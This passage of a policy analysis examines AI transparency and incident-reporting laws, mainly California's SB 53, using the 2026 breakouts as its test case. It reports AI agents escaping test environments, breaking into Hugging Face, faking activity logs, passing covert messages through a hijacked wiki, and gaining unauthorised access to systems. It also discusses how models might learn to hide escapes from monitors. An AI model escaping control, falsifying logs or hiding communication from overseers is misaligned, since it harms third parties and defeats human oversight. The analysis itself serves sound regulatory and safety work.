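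A developer must also publish a new report when it substantially modifies a model. In California, the developer's own framework defines "substantial". Google's release of an updated "Deep Think" mode in February 2026 shows why this is difficult. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises, reports that the update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model that Google said it ran on, scored 31.1%. Google said that its evaluations of the older model applied and that it had done additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a document of its own, which led the group to suspect that users had already been using the new model. A definition set by a regulator would help, and the FRONTIER Act calls for one.

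SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would both allow redactions. Under SB 53, a developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. But it does not have to send the full version to anyone, so an official would have to know what to ask for. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary, which would make excessive redactions much easier to catch. The bill would also let a developer delay publishing a report when it first releases a model in confidence for security reasons, provided that the Under Secretary receives the report on time.

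Much of this resembles an industry proposal, Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, which would have required developers to publish a framework, release a report with each new model and justify any redactions. Start-ups would have been exempt. The proposal went further than SB 53 by requiring each company to name an officer responsible for its framework and to certify publicly that it had complied. In other respects it required less than SB 53. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and models that act against their developers' intentions, but it did not list cyberattacks separately. Nor did it require companies to report incidents or to report separately on internal use.

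Two of its terms deserve caution. Its coverage test would have included a model's performance in evaluations, which would have created the incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about. It would also have given companies 30 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. That is reasonable for a missing document but makes less sense when a company has released a model without the safeguards it promised, because the public has already borne the risk.

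### Internal use

Models in internal use are the hardest case for a publication duty, because there is no release to trigger a report. Yet a developer may use its strongest model for months to write code, generate training data and test other models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Jacob Charnock and three co-authors explain that if such a model were misaligned (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or compromised by an attacker, it could distort safety research, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt its successors' training data. They also count a publicly available model as internally deployed if the developer gives it this kind of privileged work, because the danger comes from the model's access rather than from secrecy.

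Tests before release can miss problems that appear during internal use. In 2026 OpenAI described a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. If a law required a report only at release, the public and the authorities might not learn of such an episode until much later, or at all.

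SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to agree. Only officials who need the information may see the summaries, and the public cannot request them. A weakness of the Californian wording is that a developer that made no assessment in a quarter would have nothing to summarise. The developer's framework must explain how it assesses internal use, but the statute sets no minimum frequency. A drafter can fix this by requiring an assessment before a developer starts to use a new model extensively, and again at fixed intervals.

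The US laws do not specify what a summary must contain. Charnock and colleagues suggest four categories: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some of their items are concrete enough to copy into a regulation:

- the share of the company's internal computing that goes to these models
- how long the models typically run without human direction
- what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews
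- whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors
- which uses it forbids and roughly how many employees have access.

Publishing all of this could reveal a company's research strategy and next model to its rivals. Attackers, or a misaligned model, could also use details of the safeguards to get round them. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have companies publish broad summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Outsiders can do useful work with that access. For example, David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

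Confidentiality also has a drawback, and how much it matters depends on how rivals would react to the information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back more easily when each can see the other's progress, which a confidential report to an official would not show them. But Charnock and colleagues fear that a company that saw a rival move computing power to internal research would speed up to match it. Nobody has tested which reaction is more likely. Publishing the figures late and in rounded form would be a cautious start, since outsiders could follow the trend without learning what any company is doing this month.

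### How informative the documents are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives reasons and supporting quotations for every score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

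AI companies' existing practices are a more useful benchmark than nuclear power, against which a new industry would be expected to score badly. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where this combined score was 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Many promises, including those to pause development, included phrases such as "may consider".

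The scores measure only what companies commit to on paper, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a vague document. The researchers also work for SaferAI, which helped develop the standard they applied, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their main finding still matters for SB 53, because a regulator cannot enforce a commitment unless it is clear what would breach it.

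The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a broader range of information, including training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. For the 2025 edition, published that December, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, which suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice. Part of the fall in the average may reflect the new companies and revised indicators in that edition, so it does not prove that every company became more secretive. A high score also does not show that a model is safe.

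A duty to follow one's own framework may make frameworks vaguer, because a company that promises to pause at a measurable threshold risks a penalty it could avoid by promising only to "consider" pausing. Gallagher argues that Anthropic responded this way. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate and much thinner framework to satisfy the law, while its detailed policy remained voluntary. It then dropped that policy's central promise, to pause if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. This is a critic's account of one company, and Anthropic's chief scientist gave competition as a reason for the change. OpenAI also has a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose definition of loss of control closely follows the statutes' wording.

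Setting minimum contents for safety policies would limit how vague companies could make them. For each threshold, the statute could require a company to specify a test, the result that meets the threshold and the action that follows. It could also require a company with several safety policies to say which are legally binding, so that readers don't mistake a voluntary policy for an enforceable one.

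### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute over an OpenAI model in February 2026 was California's first public test of whether a published framework binds the developer that wrote it. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The company treated it as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier model, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

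Critics said that the classification should have triggered further safeguards, against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, says that the company had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. OpenAI had meant to require these safeguards for internal use only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust test of that ability and relied on substitutes, and that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not have met the standard for such safeguards.

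The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in the substitute tests and that its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, gives the critics' reading some independent support, because it had already identified cyber capability as the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind.

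The dispute ended without a public ruling, as far as is known. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a release. The state sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack and under older laws. OpenAI had meanwhile moved some way towards its critics. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses in which a model could operate tools. The attack seems to have contributed more to this than the complaint did, since OpenAI cites the attack as its reason for not relying on contained test environments alone.

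Frameworks can nevertheless constrain the developers that write them. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High, in Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The decision came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had many reasons to be careful, so it is hard to credit the framework alone.

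A few clauses would make the next dispute easier to settle. The statute can require a framework to be read as a reasonable outside reader would have understood it on the day of publication, so that the company cannot rely on private intentions. It can also require a company to publish any change to its framework before releasing a model under the new terms. SB 53 allows 30 days after the change, so a company can change its framework, release the model and explain later. SB 53's defence for reasonable statements made in good faith should stay as narrow as it is, so that it never excuses a failure to follow the framework.

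### Whether publication changes conduct

SB 53 is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on safety. Economists have better data on older disclosure laws, and the most encouraging results come from drinking water. From the late 1990s, US federal rules required water suppliers to report contaminants and violations to their customers each year, and the larger suppliers had to mail the report to every household. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It found that, among suppliers that had to mail their reports, the duty reduced total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

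Households cannot usually switch to another water supplier, so the improvement probably came from embarrassment, local politics or managers who paid more attention. This is encouraging for AI, because the people at risk are often not the developer's customers. But a water report compares a measurement with a legal limit, and a safety framework seldom allows such a clear comparison. Even with a clear limit, suppliers could influence the result. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) found in *Sampling Out* that some Massachusetts suppliers took more samples than the law required, which made violations less likely because the rule for bacteria depended on the share of samples that tested positive. An AI developer can similarly run many versions of a test and summarise the ones that went well.

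Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more complete data and found that this result did not hold. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

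Restaurant inspection scores in Los Angeles rose after grading began, but inspectors award the scores, and some of the rise may reflect generous marking. Similarly, if AI developers' safety frameworks earn better grades in a few years, the companies may simply have learned what graders look for. An evaluation of SB 53 should therefore measure outcomes using evidence that developers do not write themselves, such as outside testers' findings, and the state should start collecting that evidence before it changes the law again.

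Hospital report cards in New York and Pennsylvania did harm in their first few years. In the early 1990s the two states published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The rates allowed for how ill the patients were, but doctors knew things about their patients that the adjustment missed. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after publication. It included everyone admitted with a heart attack, not only those who had surgery, because a surgeon who turned away the sickest patients would otherwise appear to have improved. It found that the report cards shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients, raised costs and left sicker patients in worse health. The study covered only the first few years, so it leaves open whether patients gained later as they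 learned to choose better hospitals.

An AI developer can do the equivalent of turning away a sick patient by avoiding a test that the model might fail, or by deciding that the model falls just below a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, is quoted by Gallagher as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he does not believe that the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. A transparency report would reveal more of this behaviour if the developer had to list every risk test it had run on the model, including those it abandoned, and say who chose them. SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments that the developer made under its own framework.

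## Deciding which failures must be reported

A developer knows months ahead what its safety framework and transparency reports must contain. Incidents are unplanned, so the statute must specify in advance which events the developer has to report, how soon, to whom, and what the report must contain. None of the break-ins of 2026 triggered California's reporting duty, which shows how much the choice of reportable events matters.

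### The four triggers in SB 53

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident". The laboratory without revenue in the previous section would therefore have to report incidents even though it needs no safety framework. According to the text in AGORA, an event is a critical safety incident if it meets any one of four definitions:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds), or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
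2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring". The model must do this outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first and third definitions require an injury, so a developer would have nothing to report under either if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and stored them for later use. The second requires harm from a catastrophe, which the state would probably already know about. Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed.

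The legislature narrowed the duty in 2025 by amending the bill to limit some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident", according to the legislature's summary of that bill.

The injury requirement also undermines SB 53's emergency deadline. A developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority when someone is in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, but only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose a model has escaped and is altering a hospital's records, but no patient has come to harm. The third definition does not yet apply, so the developer has no duty to alert anyone unless the model also deceived the developer in the way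 the fourth definition describes. A drafter can avoid this by applying the 24-hour duty to any event in which a frontier model endangers life, whether or not it meets another definition.

### Deadlines

New York and Illinois adopted California's four definitions but shortened its main deadline. In the table, their rules come from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the EU deadlines come from the Code of Practice as reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website.

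| Rule | Main deadline | If death or serious injury is imminent | Who receives the main report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 24 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after the developer has facts for a reasonable belief | 24 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
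| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | No separate deadline | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours after the developer has facts for a reasonable belief | 24 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in |

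The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. Suppose a developer has enough evidence by 1 June for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but its lawyers and engineers are not sure until 10 July. New York and Illinois would require a report by 4 June. California would require one by 25 July, if a court accepted that the company "discovered" the incident only when it was sure. Of the 51 days between those deadlines, 12 come from California's longer reporting period and 39 from its later start.

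Any incident rule should therefore include a reasonable-belief test. Some first reports will then be wrong, so the statute should let a company correct or withdraw a report without penalty if it had reasonable grounds for making it. The EU Code handles uncertainty well. Its deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and they apply even if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm.

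The federal sponsors moved towards the stricter states. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that their earlier draft allowed 15 days. The bill would also treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate one, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a report 60 days late could cost as much as $60 million. New York sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

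### Recipients and contents

A report is only useful if the office that receives it can act on it. California chose an emergency-management office, which knows how to coordinate a response but had no particular expertise in AI models. It may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York's new office will specialise in the act, and developers will pay its costs. Illinois also sends each report to the Attorney General, the official who can sue, which may make developers' lawyers more careful about what the reports say.

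The California Office of Emergency Services' reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can report incidents in confidence. Public reports matter because outsiders sometimes find a failure first.

None of these reporting rules expressly requires a developer to warn the victim when its model attacks another company. California makes hacked companies disclose data breaches, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes, but no matching duty applies to a company whose model did the hacking. The victim needs the information more urgently than any regulator, because it may have to change passwords or check what the intruder took. A statute could require developers to notify any victim they can identify as soon as they suspect their model was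 responsible.

A developer that operates in several places may owe several reports about one event. California's office can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent, and a developer may then follow that rule instead. New York allows the same but requires a copy of the federal report. New York's approach is better because the state office can learn from incidents without asking the company to write a second report.

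California's reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. New York requires the same four items. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require more by regulation. Under the EU Code, a company must describe the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. It must say if it does not yet have some of this information. It must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

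*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that a short statement would leave open after a model escapes its test environment. How hard was the environment to leave? Did the instructions put the model under strong pressure to succeed at any cost? How long did the company take to notice, and had it seen similar behaviour before? When will it restart the test, and with what new safeguards? The answers show whether the test was badly built or the model would escape from a good one too. A developer cannot answer all these questions in 72 hours, so Arnold and Llerena suggest that, where a full report would interfere with the repair, the developer send a simple notice first and the details later.

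### The breakouts of 2026

The Hugging Face attack began with an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. According to KQED, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated test environment. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they inferred that it might hold the test answers. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

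Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026 and counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test days after Hugging Face had stopped it and said so publicly on 21 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an outside investigation found that about 700 AI agents (copies of models working on their own) took part. The site also reports that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

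Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored evidence that the targets were real, and found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three.

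In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language website in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They used it for two months to pass messages to one another and wrote about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the site. OpenAI confirmed the takeover on 5 September, although Reuters had established that its leaders had known for weeks.

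In the Hugging Face and wiki cases, someone other than the developer made the failure public first. If the duty to report begins when the developer discovers an incident, it has no effect until the developer looks for one. An incident rule therefore also needs to require developers to monitor the models they are testing.

### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

The attack does not meet the first definition because there is no report that anyone stole or altered a model's weights, and nobody was hurt. It does not meet the third, also because nobody was hurt, although a model that leaves its test environment and attacks a stranger is a natural example of a loss of control.

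The second definition partly fits the Hugging Face attack. The attack involved a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control, and SB 53 lists both among the kinds of conduct that can give rise to a catastrophic risk. But the known harm was far below the statute's threshold for a catastrophe.

Only the fourth definition is open to serious argument, and all of its conditions must hold at once. Arnold and Llerena, who wrote soon after the attack, doubted that the models had deceived OpenAI, because no public evidence at the time showed that the models had tried to hide. The later finding that agents faked their logs makes deception much easier to establish.

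KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think it arguably does not, and the wording supports their reading. The exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to defeat its controls, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, a developer could avoid the fourth definition by running its riskiest work as a test.

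The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less severe than a mass-casualty event. A regulator could answer that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company, while some falsified their records, reveal a danger that nobody had demonstrated before. The statute does not specify a baseline level of risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met, usually before anyone else knows that the question has arisen.

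California's officials concluded that the attack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". The outside investigators did not publish their findings about the faked logs until later that month, so he may have had weaker evidence of deception when he testified. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't explain why the law should exclude this incident. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

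Even a report would have told the state little. Two or three sentences could have satisfied the form, and OpenAI's voluntary statement said more.

### The same events under the other rules

Like California's law, the New York and Illinois acts would not have required a report, even if they had been in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one core template, and that template includes the injury requirements. A shorter reporting deadline would not have changed this, because the acts would not have covered the event.

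Two federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act keeps the four categories but would require developers to report weight theft and loss of control even when no one is injured. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a report within seven days when a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators or obtain unauthorised access to systems. That bill went to committee on 25 June, three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). It has a single Republican sponsor and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January.

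| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, if the model is on the European market | Yes | Yes |
| The Hugging Face attack | No, according to California | Probably, for the part played by a released model | Yes, as a loss of control | Yes |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | No | Probably, if the models were on the market | Unclear | Unclear |
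| The takeover of the German wiki | Probably not | Unclear, though OpenAI filed a report | Probably, as a loss of control | Probably |
| A model tries to escape and fails only because of a chance network fault | No | No separate report | Probably not | Yes |

The answers for the two bills assume the model meets each bill's coverage test. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Secretary of Commerce write its test within 180 days.

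Anthropic's tests are hard to classify under the FRONTIER Act because the bill does not define "loss of control". The company could argue that it never lost control of the models, because they were carrying out their instructions, and that the error was in the network connection. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it could argue that it had designed the tests to elicit break-ins. But that bill's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than California's. It applies only if the evaluation alone produced the behaviour, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. To qualify, a developer would have to show that a model which attacked a real company in a test would not do the same when used by a customer.

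The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks, but the Hugging Face case exposes a gap in the AI Act, whose duties apply once a company places a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an unreleased internal research model. However, OpenAI has signed the Code, which commits signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved, and the Code's deadlines apply even if a model contributed only indirectly. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe, OpenAI probably had to report that model's part in the attack.

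Nobody has settled the point. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about the wiki, but neither has said which duty the report was meant to fulfil. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, although the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". The takeover did no measurable damage, and The Next Web notes that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without a concrete consequence.

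### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The Next Web reports that the company defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to keep models from getting round a company's internal controls.

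The definition has one clear advantage over the statute. It covers conduct that "could" cause harm, so a developer would not have to wait for an injury before reporting. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack, in which the models used stolen credentials to get in, even though it was unclear at first whether they had taken any customer data.

The definition would have missed much of the rest. The wiki was a disused public site, so taking it over may have compromised nothing confidential. In another case, which OpenAI disclosed the day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which need not involve anyone's secrets either. The definition would also exclude a model that roamed OpenAI's own network without reaching a third party, even though a warning would do the most good at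 that stage. It would exclude the theft of a model's weights by copying, too.

Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. But California does not appear to have adopted it. The expert group whose recommendations Newsom received in November also wanted developers to report more kinds of incident, so a wider definition is likely to return in 2027.

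### How broad the triggers should be

The main argument for broad triggers is that a regulator learns most from failures it would not otherwise hear about. Arnold and Llerena point out that if developers report only mass deaths or enormous losses, the government learns only what it could read in the news. They also object to making the duty depend on conclusions such as "deception" or "increased catastrophic risk", because it usually takes an investigation to establish those, and the report is what prompts the investigation. In their view, loss of control or deception should be enough to require a report, but the law should also cover unexpected events and events that show advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose a failure of safety or security.

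Near misses belong on that list because developers can learn from them when little harm has been done. Engineers can learn nearly as much about a test environment from a model that gets out and is stopped by a further barrier as from one that gets past that barrier too. Under the EU Code, companies provide data on near misses only as part of the report on a related serious incident, so a company with twenty near misses and no serious incident would report none of them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a separate report if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented it. This clause does not apply if the safeguards worked, which excludes many routine events.

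That bill is too broad in other respects. It would require developers to report capabilities, such as an ability to speed up serious cyberattacks, even if nothing has gone wrong. Most new frontier models might trigger this requirement. A regulator should know about these capabilities, but the transparency report and the summaries of internal use are better places to disclose them than an emergency channel.

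The strongest practical objection to broad triggers is that they would produce too many reports. Suppose six developers each detect 20 escape attempts a week, most of them trivial, and must report every one. The office would receive 6,240 reports a year. An analyst who needs half a day for each could read about 440 in a year, so the office would need about 14 analysts, and the few reports that mattered would wait in the same queue as the rest. Suppose instead that the law required a full report only when an attempt reached a system outside the developer's control. If 2% of attempts did, the office would receive about 125 full reports a year, which one analyst could read in a little over three months. The developers could list the other attempts in quarterly tables, 24 a year in total.

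These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the size of the report should depend on the event. Arnold and Llerena similarly propose a light reporting duty for many kinds of event, with detailed reports only for narrower categories. They would also have companies report less urgent events periodically, and let the regulator drop a type of event from the list once everyone understands it. The EU Code already lets a company combine similar incidents in one report.

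A drafter could turn this into three duties. Within 24 hours, a developer would report any event in which its model endangers life or is still active in someone else's systems. Within 72 hours, it would report any unauthorised access by its model to an outside system, any theft of weights, and any case in which a model disabled or falsified the records used to monitor it. Every quarter, it would list the escapes and attempted escapes that stayed within its own network. An engineer can usually tell on the day whether a model connected to a computer it had no permission to use, but lawyers could argue for months over whether the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

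### Escapes that become harder to see

A duty to report every escape can also encourage people to hide escapes. If staff know that logging an escape will lead to a report and questions from lawyers, they may record it as a software fault, or leave a monitor switched off during a risky test. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, a company will hide an escape if reporting it would harm the company more than the expected penalty for silence.

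Models may learn to conceal escapes without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever a monitor catches it trying to escape, and treats a fall in detected attempts as success. The penalty discourages escape attempts, but it also favours versions of the model whose attempts the monitor misses. Detected attempts could therefore fall because the model tries less often or because it hides its attempts better. The faked logs at OpenAI show that models can already falsify evidence of what they do. No AI incident law has been in force long enough to show whether reporting duties make this worse, but a drafter can easily reduce the risk.

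The simplest precaution is to make developers report how good their monitoring is. A company can measure this by staging escape attempts and recording how many its monitors catch. Suppose one developer reports 20 real attempts and catches 40 of 50 staged ones, a detection rate of 80%. It probably had about 25 real attempts. Another reports 5 real attempts but catches only 5 of 50 staged ones, or 10%, which suggests it had about 50 real attempts, twice as many as the first developer. These estimates assume that real attempts are as easy to detect as staged ones, so they will be too low if models hide their real attempts well.

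The law should also avoid punishing companies for detecting many incidents. A regulator can still fine them for late or false reports, or for failing to monitor. It should not publish a ranking of developers by number of incidents, because the company with the weakest monitors could rank best. SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring the state's annual incident reports, which begin in 2027, to be anonymous and aggregated. However, the first report may contain very little if the breakouts of 2026 do not count as incidents.

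### Who writes the definition

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), another US law, shows the risk of leaving difficult terms to be defined later. It requires operators of services such as power and water to report serious cyberattacks to the federal government within 72 hours. Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to define by regulation which companies and incidents the duty covers. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reported that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years after the act passed. The institute saw the same danger in the phrase "critical safety incident", because nobody can enforce the duty until its terms are clear.

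California avoided that delay by putting its definitions in the statute, and its duty took effect about three months after Newsom signed the bill. But only the legislature can change those definitions, so when the Hugging Face attack fell outside them, the Office of Emergency Services could point this out but could not widen them. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena would give the regulator a narrow power to refine the list of incidents.

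A statute can combine the two approaches by listing events that developers must report from the first day and letting the regulator clarify or add to the list. The list should remain in force while the regulator works on changes, so that a delay like CIRCIA's would leave developers with an imperfect duty to report instead of none. The power to remove events needs more care, since a developer would have good reason to lobby for a removal after an embarrassing report. Before removing a type of event, the regulator could be required to show, from the reports it has already received, that it would learn nothing new from more reports of that type.

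## Protecting companies that report their own failures

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, using evidence that came partly from OpenAI itself. The company had published accounts of its models' misconduct that no law required, and it had told the state's investigators about failures the public did not know about. No court has ruled on the case yet, but every frontier developer now has a reason to ask how a report to the government might harm it. A legislature can reduce that risk in several ways, from promising confidentiality to granting full immunity.

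### California's case

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims against OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring, but that it broke its own policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack.

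The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that affects a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm to outsiders outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The complaint's title page lists the laws behind these two claims but not SB 53.

The complaint covers more than Hugging Face, including unauthorised access to code repositories, reference websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. It also describes an episode in which swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

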